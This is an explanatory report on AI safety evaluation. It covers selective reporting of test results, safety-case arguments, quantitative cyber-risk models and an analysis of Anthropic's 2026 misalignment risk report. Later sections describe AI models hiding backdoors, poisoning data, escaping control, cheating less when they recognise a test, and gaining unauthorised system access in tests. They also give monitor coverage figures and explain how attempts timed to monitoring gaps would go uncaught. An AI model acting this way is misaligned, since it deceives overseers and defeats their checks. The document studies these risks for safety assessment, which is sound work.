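The intercept *a* is the predicted result of a test with a standard error of zero, which selection supposedly would not affect. It cannot be estimated from the eight tests, because they all have a standard error of 0.40 and every line that passes through 0.45 at that standard error fits equally well. A slope of 0 gives a corrected effect of 0.45, and a slope of −1 gives 0.85.

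Tests of different sizes would at least allow an estimate. Suppose four large tests with standard errors of 0.2 average 0.7, and four small ones with standard errors of 0.6 average 0.2. The line through these averages has a slope of −1.25 and an intercept of 0.95, which is higher than either average. If the true effect is the same in every test, the 95% interval around the intercept runs from 0.53 to 1.37. If the true effects vary as much as they seemed to in the eight-test example, with a τ² of 0.33, the interval runs from −0.03 to 1.93.

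The correction could also be entirely wrong. Small AI tests often involve long agent tasks or human experts, while large ones are automated conversations. If the new model really is better behaved on long tasks, the small tests will show smaller increases in failure even if no results are missing. The correction would then remove a real difference between settings. With log odds ratios, the standard errors also depend on the same failure counts as the estimates, which can by itself produce a slope in the line.

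**Selection models** combine the distribution of results before selection with the probability that a result is reported, given its p-value. The analyst finds the average effect that makes the published results most probable, after accounting for the results that were left out. The table applies such a model to the eight-test example. It assumes that the developer is less likely to report a test on which the new model is significantly worse, and that results before selection are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.70.

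| Chance of reporting a significantly worse result, relative to any other | Corrected average | Odds ratio | Expected number of such results among the eight reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.45 | 1.57 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 0.62 | 1.86 | 2.0 |
| 25% | 0.79 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 0.99 | 2.7 | 1.1 |

The actual number is two (tests G and H). All four rows are compatible with this, so the evaluator can't tell from the data which row is right, even though the rows imply very different risks. An evaluator with hundreds of results might be able to estimate how strong the selection was from a sudden drop in frequency just beyond the significance threshold, but with only eight results the evaluator has to assume how strong it was.

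The table is still useful as a sensitivity analysis. For a developer that would hold back the model at an odds ratio of 2, modest suppression would not change the decision, but hiding three-quarters of the alarming results would. Corrections of this kind are a reason to ask for the missing results, but they do not adequately replace them.

### Preventing selection

The most direct remedy is a list of planned tests, fixed before anyone runs them. Medicine has tried this on a large scale through prospective registration, which medical journals made a condition of publication in the mid-2000s and a 2007 law made compulsory for many American trials. Turner and colleagues compared older antidepressants with four that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported 11% of the negative trials for the older drugs and 47% for the newer ones, and the inflation of the average effect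 fell from 0.10 to 0.05.

Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major part, but they also mention lawsuits and publicity around antidepressants. More than half of the negative trials were still not reported accurately, and the authorities had left more than $5 billion in fines uncollected. Registration works only if someone compares the registry with what was published and acts on the differences. Registered Reports partly avoid this problem because a journal decides whether to publish a study before the researchers run it. For AI, Ulurmak and Kurban recommend registering test protocols and keeping null results.

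A fixed list of tests has a drawback in safety work, because testers who notice something odd need to follow it up with tests that aren't on the list, and these may produce the most important findings. Testers can still run them if the report labels them as unplanned and leaves them out of the average for the planned tests.

Complete run logs let readers correct for selection among runs of the same test. If a developer ran test A five times, readers can use the log to average all five results, with a standard error of 0.40/√5 = 0.18. Without a log, readers need at least the number of runs to make any correction. If they know that a result is the best of five equivalent runs, they can add back the expected shift of 0.47, and the corrected result has a standard error of about 0.27.

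The reporting standard in *Audit Cards* (2025) covers who the evaluators were, what access they had and who reviewed their work. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) combined existing databases into a record of 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. A result from a single source could therefore easily have been different if somebody else had run the test.

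Readers can learn more about published results from these cards, but the cards cannot include unpublished ones. Their designers chose to extract information from published sources because evaluators rarely fill in long forms, and left advance commitments to separate registration systems. A developer could complete every field for eight favourable tests and still omit four bad ones.

Outside testers can fill some of these gaps by running the missing tests. Gray Swan promises to run each new release on its benchmarks and publish every result, and it keeps the questions private so that they stay out of training data. Publishing every result can still leave gaps if some tests aren't run. Gray Swan's report on Gemini 4 Neon contains eight results, while the tracker has 17 benchmarks. Companies' terms of service can also discourage outside testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine companies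 restricted benchmarking or competitive use in ways that might deter outside evaluators, and they propose legal protection for benchmarking in the public interest.

### When secrecy is a good reason

Some omissions are justified, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon, or of an attack that defeats its safeguards, could cause the harm the test was meant to prevent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this reason for not publishing everything about the company's safety work. It also cites commercial sensitivity, for example about computing power and training.

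The risk of helping attackers is a strong reason to withhold methods and transcripts, but a weaker reason to withhold the fact that a test took place. A developer can usually say what kind of test it ran, how many runs it made and whether the result raised or lowered its concern without helping an attacker. But sometimes even this is risky. For example, news that a model did well on a particular weapons task could help an attacker choose a model. Commercial sensitivity is a more doubtful reason to withhold results. It may be real, but almost any unflattering result is commercially sensitive, and readers cannot tell whether an omission protects the public or the developer's sales.

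A trusted outsider who sees the full list can tell the difference. METR has already reviewed an unredacted risk report and commented on what Anthropic removed from the public version. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Such a reviewer could compare the tests a developer ran with those it reported, much as Turner compared the FDA's files with the journals. The reviewer could state that four tests were missing and that their results were worse than average without revealing any hazardous detail. This works only if the developer cannot veto the statement and the reviewer has access to the run logs, because a list the developer prepared for the review could have the same gaps as its public report.

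## Combining unlike evidence in a structured argument

Even a complete list of results usually includes evidence that can't be combined by averaging. Suppose a developer claims that its new model, with its planned safeguards, will not give low-skilled criminals substantial help with cyberattacks, and that it has three pieces of evidence. The model scored 70% on a computer security quiz. Experts red-teamed the safeguards for two days, trying to get past them as an attacker would, and failed. During a month of limited release, the developer found no confirmed misuse in the usage log.

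The quiz result is a share of questions, the red-team result is the outcome of one search, and the log result is a count of events among an unknown number of attempts. They have no common unit, so their average would be meaningless, but all three bear on the claim. Criminals get substantial help only if the model is capable enough and its safeguards fail, and if both were true, some misuse would probably show up in the log. The developer has to write down this reasoning to combine the results.

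### The parts of a safety case

Safety engineers combine unlike evidence in a safety case. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues quote an official definition of a safety case as, in essence, an understandable and valid argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. They add that the argument should explain the purpose of each piece of evidence.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to AI and cybercrime. It starts from a template by Goemans and other researchers for an inability argument, which holds that a model cannot cause the harm. A control argument holds that the model could cause the harm but safeguards prevent it, and a trustworthiness argument holds that the model can be relied on not to cause it. Inability arguments are the simplest, but they stop working as models improve. A developer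 could hardly use one for a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted because of its potential for misuse.

For new kinds of attack that nobody can test for in advance, the cyber case relies on the developer noticing them and shutting the model down.

| Part of the argument | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The developer can detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. |
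| Sub-claims | Monitoring detects the attack within one day. Staff revise the safety case within five days. Staff take the model offline within one more day. |
| Side-claim | The three steps follow one another without delay. |
| Evidence | Staff successfully tested the emergency shutdown. |
| Defeater | Managers might not follow the shutdown procedure under commercial pressure. |

A side-claim is an assumption that makes a step valid. Without the one in the table, all three sub-claims could be true and the shutdown could still take ten days.

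A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the argument. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a record of attacks that went unnoticed for months. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence itself, such as an error in recording the shutdown test. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence, even if accurate, doesn't support the claim. For example, a shutdown that worked perfectly in a test may be weak evidence of what managers would do when a shutdown costs them money.

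Barrett and colleagues use a method called Assurance 2.0, developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. The developer builds the positive argument, searches for defeaters, and then decides whether any remaining doubts are small enough to accept. Until someone resolves a defeater, the claim it affects and every claim that depends on that claim count as unsupported. This is much stricter than averaging, in which a serious objection to one test would only reduce that test's weight.

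The search works best if outsiders take part, because the people who write a safety case want it to succeed. Barrett and colleagues describe an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. One reviewer said the team found the risk partly because they had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

### When every step must hold

The shutdown argument is a chain, since it fails if any of its parts fails. Assurance 2.0 offers two ways to calculate confidence in a chain. The product method multiplies the probabilities that the parts hold:

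confidence = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*

The sum-of-doubts method adds up the probabilities that they do not:

confidence ≥ 1 − [(1 − *p*₁) + (1 − *p*₂) + … + (1 − *pₙ*)]

Barrett and colleagues assign illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% to the three sub-claims, given the evidence for each. The product of these is 43%, and doubts about the four side-claims reduce it to about 20%. The other method subtracts the sum of all the doubts from 100%, and it gives a confidence of zero because that sum exceeds 100%.

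They then ask how sure one would have to be of each of the seven components to be 95% sure of the claim. If all seven are equally certain, the answer is 99.3% by either method:

0.95^(1/7) = 0.993 and 1 − 0.05/7 = 0.993

This is only a fragment of a safety case. In a case with 50 components, each would need to be 99.9% certain. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could be that confident about future events, such as whether managers will shut down a profitable product.

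The paper says that both methods assume independent claims, but the sum-of-doubts bound holds without that assumption, because the chance that at least one part fails can never exceed the sum of the separate chances. The product method does assume independence, and is often too pessimistic. The same team and budget may support monitoring, revision and shutdown, so these are likely to succeed or fail together. If two parts are each 90% certain, the probability that both hold is 81% if their failures are independent and 90% if they always fail together.

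Both methods also penalise thoroughness, because adding an uncertain step always lowers the result. A developer could therefore raise the apparent confidence in its safety case by leaving out awkward assumptions. Assurance 2.0 allows manual adjustments to compensate, but these are subjective. Comparing two developers' safety cases by their final percentages could thus favour the less careful developer.

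### When one line of support may suffice

A claim can also have separate lines of support, or legs, each meant to establish it on its own. For example, a developer might argue that criminals cannot get past the safeguards, and that the model knows too little to help anyone who does. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, used a probabilistic model to analyse a two-legged argument about software. They compared the argument to a system with two versions of a program, only one of which has to work. Such a system should be more reliable than either version alone, and a two-legged argument should likewise give more confidence than either leg alone.

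How much confidence an extra leg adds depends on whether the legs can fail together. Suppose each leg has a 10% chance of being unsound, and the claim is true if at least one leg is sound. The table compares this case with a chain of two parts that each have a 10% chance of failing.

| Source of the doubts | Confidence if both parts must hold | Confidence if either leg is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Independent causes | 81% | 99% |
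| A shared cause accounts for about half of each doubt | 85% | 95% |
| One shared cause accounts for all of both doubts | 90% | 90% |

If the parts of an argument tend to fail together, a chain that needs every step to hold is more likely to succeed than if the steps failed independently, but separate legs that each support the conclusion add less to one another. Two independent legs that each leave 10% doubt leave 1% together, but if about half of each leg's doubt comes from a shared source, more than 5% remains. For example, poor elicitation could make a model look less knowledgeable than it is and also make attacks on its safeguards look harmless. The second argument would then add much less support than an independent one.

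A favourable second leg can even reduce confidence. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and one automated monitor checks both its tests and its usage log. The monitor has a 10% chance of being broken, in which case it never flags anything. If it works, then in the tests it flags a dangerous model 90% of the time and never flags a safe one. The tests produce no flags, so the probability that the model is dangerous falls to 2.1%.

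The usage log then shows no flags either. Over that many conversations, a working monitor would raise no flags 1% of the time for a dangerous model and 10% of the time for a safe one, since false alarms are likely even when the model is safe. If the monitor works, the lack of flags therefore favours safety by ten to one. But a broken monitor never raises flags, so the lack of flags also makes it more likely that the monitor is broken, in which case the test results are worthless too. Overall, the probability of danger rises to 5.6%.

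### Whether varied evidence is stronger

Barrett and colleagues give a formula for how much a second piece of evidence, E₂, adds to a first, E₁:

confidence after both / confidence after E₁ = P(E₂ if the claim is true, given E₁) / P(E₂ given E₁)

A second piece of evidence adds most when it would be unlikely if the claim were false. Suppose a developer is 80% confident in a claim after a set of tests, and a further test has a 90% chance of a favourable result if the claim is true. If the chance is only 30% when the claim is false, a favourable result raises confidence to 92%. If the further test resembles the earlier ones and the chance is 80% even when the claim is false, a favourable result raises confidence only to 82%.

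Varied evidence is not always better, though. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed that repeating one test can sometimes provide more support than running two different ones. This can happen if the tests may be unreliable. Suppose each test has a 20% chance of being reliable, in which case it is always right. Otherwise it raises an alarm at random 20% of the time. The likelihood ratios for two alarms are

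same test twice: (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2²) / (0.8 × 0.2²) = 7.3

two different tests: [(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2)]² = 5.1

An unreliable test would rarely raise two alarms in a row by chance, so a repeated alarm is evidence that the test is reliable. If both 20% figures were 50%, the ratio would be 5 for one test repeated and 9 for two different tests, so the two different tests would be stronger evidence.

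This exception rarely applies to AI evaluation, because it requires an unreliable test to make independent random errors each time, and a faulty grader usually repeats its errors. If the second alarm from the same test were guaranteed to match the first, it would add no information, and the ratio would stay at 2.25, the value for a single alarm. Two different tests would then be much more informative.

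### When doubt about the claim dominates

A safety claim may itself contain a probability, such as "the chance of serious harm this year is at most 0.1%". Confidence in that claim is a separate quantity. Barrett and colleagues compare the claim to a weather forecast, which may be more or less trustworthy whatever chance of sunshine it gives. A developer can often gain confidence by making a weaker claim, so readers need both numbers to interpret either one.

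Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, start from the premise that people can rarely be certain of a claim about safety or reliability. A simple worst-case calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an evaluator has confidence 1 − *x* that the probability of harm is at most *y*. If the claim is true, the worst case is a probability of *y*. If it is false, the evaluator has said nothing about the probability, so the worst case is that harm is certain. The overall probability of harm is then at most

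*x* × 1 + (1 − *x*) × *y* = *x* + *y* − *xy*

For someone who is 95% sure of a 0.1% bound, this is

0.05 + 0.001 − 0.00005 = 5.1%

Nearly all of the total comes from the 5% doubt about the argument. Lowering the bound from 0.1% to zero would reduce the total only to 5%, while raising confidence in the argument from 95% to 99% would reduce it to 1.1%. A developer in this position should therefore check the argument, for example by looking for faulty graders or untested uses, before trying to establish a lower failure rate.

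Having 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 0.1% is compatible with failure probabilities of both 0.03% and 5.1%, depending on what makes up the other 5%. The higher figure assumes that harm is certain if the claim is false, which may seem extreme. Zero failures in 3,000 independent runs would also support the 0.1% bound at 95% confidence, and an evaluator who trusted those runs completely, and who had started by treating every failure rate as equally likely, would expect a rate of about 0.03%. If the other 5% is only bad luck in sampling, then even if the bound is wrong, the true rate is probably just above it. If the 5% includes the possibility that the model behaved well because it recognised the tests, the true rate could be far higher.

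If an evaluator can justify a limit on the probability of harm even when the claim is false, they can use that limit to bound the total probability. With a limit of 10% in that case, the total would be about 0.6%. But the limit needs its own evidence, which cannot come from the tests already in doubt.

### Risk models that lead from tests to harm

A safety case shows whether a claim has support. A quantitative risk model estimates how much harm to expect, by following the steps from a model's abilities to the damage. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out such a method for SaferAI, a research organisation. The analyst chooses scenarios, breaks each into parts, and estimates the harm without AI. The analyst then selects test results as indicators, asks experts how those results would change each part, and combines the estimates.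 For cyberattacks,

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Because the factors multiply, modest increases in each can greatly increase the expected damage. If AI raises all four by 50%, the expected damage becomes about 5.1 times as large (1.5⁴). If experts can say only that each factor rises by between 20% and 100%, the expected damage could be anywhere from about 2 to 16 times as large.

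*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It divides each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard list of 14 attacker objectives such as gaining access to a network or stealing data. The attacker has to complete every step, so the model multiplies the steps' probabilities of success. Adding steps therefore lowers the estimated chance that the attack succeeds, just as adding steps to a safety case lowers confidence in its conclusion. Some steps offer alternative techniques. If two independent techniques each work half the time and the attacker can try both, the step succeeds 75% of the time.

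#### Asking experts

The indicators are two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. No data connect a score on either to the success of real attacks, so the researchers asked experts to estimate the relationship. A typical question was how likely a criminal group would be to complete a certain step of an attack if it had a model that could solve every task up to a given difficulty.

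Nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists invited agreed to take part. For each question, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again. One scenario, in which criminals hold small companies' data to ransom, had ten factors and five difficulty levels per benchmark, so it could require 50 estimates from each expert.

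This took so long that the experts covered only that scenario. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five kinds of cybersecurity expert, and a human specialist looked for implausible answers. A Monte Carlo simulation then drew values at random from the experts' ranges many times, taking all the values in each draw from a single expert, and calculated the damage each time. This produces a distribution of possible damage instead of one figure.

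#### How much the answer depends on the experts

The simulations suggested that the best AI models of autumn 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing. A model that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks would increase it considerably more. Models have improved greatly since then, so the second result may now be more relevant.

Two scenarios showed a decrease, which was partly an artefact. The simulated experts sometimes gave a narrower and more symmetrical range than the estimate without AI. This removed some of the very high values and lowered the average, even where the experts expected little change.

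In the ransom scenario, the human and simulated experts' probabilities for individual steps differed by 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The resulting estimated increases in total damage could differ by more than a factor of ten. The average of the human distribution lay above the middle half of the values, so a minority of very high estimates largely determined it.

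The humans were not always consistent either. One gave an estimate that was a third of the figure without AI, apparently overlooking that figure, and another gave the same answer for every difficulty level. The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the humans did, but this is weak evidence that they were right. Five roles played by one language model share its errors, so together they may provide little more evidence than one expert.

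The link from benchmark score to real attacks is therefore the weakest part of the calculation. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues add that poor elicitation would make every estimate based on the score too low. They expect the probability of poor elicitation, once included, to influence the result more than any other number in the model. The cyber models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI model. A developer with strong safeguards could multiply the risk estimate by the chance that an attacker gets past them, and red-team results would help estimate that chance.

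### Combining three results in a Bayesian network

The SaferAI models are Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects the probability of another. When an analyst enters new evidence at one node, Bayes' rule updates the others.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such networks to judge when a model's cyber risk has become intolerable. The evidence could include benchmarks, red-teaming, reports of real attacks and expert opinion. In the paper's phishing example, one node is how much AI increases the number of attacks. That node's probabilities might depend on how easily attackers can get suitable AI tools and how well current filters detect phishing.

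An analyst can add expert opinion to the network as if it were a small set of data. Suppose experts think an attack succeeds 20% of the time, and the analyst gives this opinion the weight of ten observed attacks. If 30 of 50 real attacks then succeed, the updated estimate is (2 + 30)/(10 + 50) = 53%. The experts' opinion would have affected the estimate much more if there had been only five real attacks.

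A small network can also combine the quiz, the red-team exercise and the usage log. The probabilities here are invented. Before seeing any evidence, the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is capable enough to help criminals substantially and a 50% chance that criminals can get past its safeguards. The developer treats these as independent, and criminals get substantial help only if both are true.

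A capable model would score as well as this one on the quiz 90% of the time, and a less capable model would do so 30% of the time. If the safeguards were weak, the red team would still fail 40% of the time. If criminals were getting substantial help, the log would contain no confirmed misuse 50% of the time, compared with 95% if they weren't.

| Evidence so far | Model is capable | Safeguards are weak | Criminals get substantial help |
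|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| High quiz score | 56% | 50% | 28% |
| Red team also fails | 56% | 29% | 16% |
| Log also shows no misuse | 53% | 23% | 9% |

Each result changes the part of the argument it concerns, and the network then updates the probability of the claim. If the red team had found a way past the safeguards, the final probability would have been 40% instead of 9%, with the same quiz score and log. A weighted average with fixed weights would not reproduce this, because how much a bypass matters depends on what the model can do.

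The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Original value | New value | Criminals get substantial help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A less capable model scores this well on the quiz | 30% | 10% | 13% |
| A less capable model scores this well on the quiz | 30% | 80% | 5% |
| The red team misses weak safeguards | 40% | 10% | 3% |
| The red team misses weak safeguards | 40% | 80% | 15% |

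The combined result ranges from 1.6% with the two most reassuring values to 22% with the two most alarming ones. The developer would learn most from measuring how often such a red team misses a known weakness, perhaps by planting some for it to find.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge serious limits to larger networks. Researchers have no data set of intolerable AI risks to check them against. Security companies may exaggerate threats that their products address, which would bias the inputs. Someone also has to keep revising a network's structure as attackers change their methods, because updating the probabilities will not add a missing route to harm.

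### Are the numbers invented precision?

Many safety engineers distrust such calculations. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners about how they gain confidence in safety cases. Thirteen viewed quantitative methods negatively and one viewed them positively. Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce the qualitative information behind a claim to a single number. Bloomfield and Rushby think the absolute values their own method produces mean little, and recommend using the method to compare arguments or find weak points. Murray and colleagues similarly advise against basing decisions on the exact figures in their cyber report.

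The usual alternative is to rate risks in words, but this hides the same judgments. Jackson and colleagues list the capability thresholds that AI companies have set, several of which depend on whether a model provides "meaningful" or "sufficient" uplift. Two people could agree that a model provides "meaningful" uplift while imagining very different amounts of harm. Verbal ratings are especially unhelpful when a conclusion depends on several steps all holding. If seven independent steps are each "very likely" to hold, the chance that they all hold is 48% if "very likely" means 90%, and 93% if it means 99%. An assessor who uses only words still has to decide how likely the conclusion is, and readers cannot check how they did it.

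Numerical predictions are also easier to prove wrong. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues give the example of a model predicting a tenfold increase in damage. If reported damage barely changes, someone should review the model, whereas almost any outcome could be consistent with a prediction of a "significant" increase. This check is difficult in practice because AI models, attackers and defences all change at once. The researchers hope to run a fairer test by publishing predictions before controlled studies of how much AI helps attackers.

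A third option is a fixed scoring rule with no probabilities. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, score the security controls of AI software projects from 0 to 3 and use set rules to rate how feasible each type of attack is. The same scores always produce the same ratings, which makes the process easy to audit. But people chose the rules, and the ratings do not estimate how often attacks will happen. A developer weighing a model's benefits against its risks would have to estimate that separately.

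The critics are right that writing down a probability does not make it accurate, and the tenfold gap between human and simulated experts shows how large the error can be. But verbal ratings would have hidden that gap. Numbers do the most harm when a developer publishes only the final estimate. In the invented cyber example, "9%" alone would overstate what the developer knows. If the developer instead reported "between 2% and 22%, depending mainly on how often the red team misses a weakness", readers could see which assumption to challenge.

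## How published risk reports reach an overall rating

Developers who publish an overall risk judgment usually express it in words. In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment as "low", up from "very low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives the argument for this rating in unusual detail, so readers can follow it from the evidence and see which steps are weak.

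The 186-page report covers three threats: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development (R&D), and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment part has the most formal argument, which mainly concerns Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased, slightly more capable model that Anthropic calls Model 2, as they stood on 15 July. Anthropic counts a model's internal computation as misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution, but it excludes honest mistakes.

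### Eight pathways and three kinds of misalignment

Anthropic lists eight pathways from misalignment to catastrophe. A model could do poor work on safety research in general or deliberately undermine particular safety projects. It could help future misaligned models by hiding backdoors in code or poisoning their training data. It could escape control by copying itself to outside computers or by running unmonitored inside the company. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

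For harm through these pathways that nobody engineered, Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of misalignment. Known misalignment is a form that the company has reason to think exists. Unknown severe misalignment is pervasive if it appears across a broad range of inputs, and context-dependent if it needs conditions so narrow that training and testing could miss them. The risk from each kind is a product of three terms:

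risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it exists × share of that harm not prevented

The total is the sum of these three products, plus the risk from other pathways and the risk from misalignment that someone engineered. Anthropic rates the terms in words:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability that it exists | Expected harm if it exists | Prevention of catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|---|
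| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | Not rated | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Rated together with harm | Low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

Claim 7 is that the eight pathways are sufficient, and Claim 8 is that the risk from engineered misalignment is low.

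The formula is true by definition, but verbal ratings are hard to multiply. Suppose "very low" means a 1% probability and "somewhat likely" means that Anthropic would prevent 60% of the harm. Unknown pervasive misalignment then contributes, in expectation, 0.4% of a harm whose severity Anthropic has not rated. Whether that is "very low" depends on how bad the harm would be and on what "very low" means.

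The third term also has to be estimated on the assumption that the first has gone wrong. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejects Claim 6 for this reason. If a model were pervasively misaligned and nobody knew, Anthropic's tests and monitoring would already have failed to detect it, so they would be less likely to prevent the harm. Mowshowitz also doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much safer than the pervasive kind, since the model could be misaligned whenever it is confident nobody is testing it.

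### Four supports for "very unlikely"

Claim 3, that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, has four supports. Each has its own rating, and none is as strong as the conclusion.

| Support | Main reason | How likely it makes this kind of misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | Earlier Anthropic models with similar training showed no sign of it | Unlikely |
| 3.2 | Models that researchers deliberately made misaligned misbehaved in obvious ways | Somewhat unlikely |
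| 3.3 | The training processes used would probably not have produced it without visible signs | Somewhat unlikely |
| 3.4 | Anthropic's alignment assessment did not find it | Unlikely |

Several weak reasons can justify a strong conclusion, but how strong depends on the starting point and on what the reasons share. The probabilities in the following illustration are invented. Suppose "unlikely" means 15% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, and that a judge would have said 50% before seeing any evidence. The likelihood ratios are then 0.15/0.85 = 0.176 and 0.30/0.70 = 0.429. If the supports are independent, the odds of misalignment become

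0.176² × 0.429² = 0.0057

which is a probability of about 0.6%. But if the judge had started at 30%, the two "somewhat unlikely" supports would have changed nothing, and the combined probability would be about 7%. The four ratings therefore do not determine an answer without a statement of what the judge believed beforehand.

The supports also all depend on Claim 1, which is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. Support 3.1 depends on it most directly, because a clean record in earlier models is reassuring only if they could not have hidden their misbehaviour. Support 3.4 depends on it because a model with strong covert capabilities could pass the alignment assessment. Supports 3.2 and 3.3 depend on it less directly. Support 3.2 is based on obvious misbehaviour in deliberately misaligned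 models, which is weak evidence about a model that can conceal its own, and 3.3 assumes that trouble during training would have been visible.

The next table keeps the 50% starting point. It is based on the assumptions that a misaligned model would look exactly like a safe one on some or all of the supports if Claim 1 is false, and that models' covert capabilities are unrelated to whether they are misaligned.

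| Chance that Claim 1 is false | Probability of misalignment if only 3.1 and 3.4 would then fail | Probability of misalignment if all four would then fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 1.4% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 4.0% | 17% |

If there is a 20% chance that Claim 1 is false and all four supports depend on it completely, together they are no more reassuring than one "unlikely" support taken at face value. A rating of "very unlikely" therefore requires either great confidence in Claim 1 or good reasons to think that some supports would hold without it. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false, and lists as a limitation the possibility that covert capabilities are stronger than it believes.

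The evidence for Claim 1 comes mainly from tests in which models performed poorly when they had to reason without visible steps, leave relevant thoughts out of their written reasoning, disguise their actions or misbehave only in selected cases. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but objects that a model whose covert capabilities were strong enough to make it false might recognise such tests and hide its ability.

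In one of Anthropic's own experiments, researchers trained an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek reward by whatever means worked. It often cheated on a set of impossible coding tasks, but cheated much less when the prompt presented them as a test for cheating. It often explained in its reasoning that the test called for not cheating. A model without this training barely changed its behaviour. The researchers could read the trained model's reasons, which supports Claim 1, but an assessment that counted only its actions would have made it look much better behaved than it was.

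### Whether anyone is looking

A lack of covert capabilities reduces risk only if someone examines what models do openly. Claim 5 includes this argument: a model that wanted to cause harm would probably have to try several times, many attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors, the monitors would catch at least one, and staff would then prevent the harm.

According to Mowshowitz's account of the monitoring system, one monitor based on Opus 4.8 reads a 25% sample of potentially consequential actions in the most common coding tools. A second stage removes false alarms, reducing them about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discarded most of the genuine ones. Staff then review about 50 records a week. Suppose this monitor flags every harmful attempt in its sample and the second stage keeps half of them. The chance of catching any one attempt is 12.5%, and the chance of catching at least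 one of *n* attempts is

1 − 0.875ⁿ

or 49% for five attempts and 93% for twenty. A second monitor, based on Opus 4.6, covers more of the traffic and would raise these figures. But the calculation assumes that attempts are as likely as other actions to fall within the sample. If a model makes every attempt where nobody is monitoring, more attempts do not help. Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps, and that simple ways to disable the monitoring exist. It adds that Mythos 5 and Model 2 did not name these weaknesses when asked to guess the most important ones.

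Events in 2026 tested this assumption. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases in July by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That scan missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic found the fourth case, which dated from January, in August while collecting material for METR. A wider search of 481 million transcripts then found the same four cases and no others of similar or worse severity.

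Claude had little reason to hide its actions in what it had been told was a simulation, yet one case went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic could therefore miss serious misbehaviour even if Claim 1 is true. The wider search is better evidence than the first search, although it also relied on automated filters and on Claude to review what they flagged.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk changed little at first:

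| Date | Models | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

The scale is coarse, so a reader comparing only labels can miss a change in risk. Anthropic said in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview that the risk had risen, but it kept the same label. The summary of the Mythos 5 system card listed the risk as "low" until 25 June, when Anthropic corrected it to "very low" to match the main text.

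By August, Anthropic rated Mythos 5 and other models "low", citing greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity tests. It believed its arguments probably still supported "very low" and presented the higher rating as a precaution.

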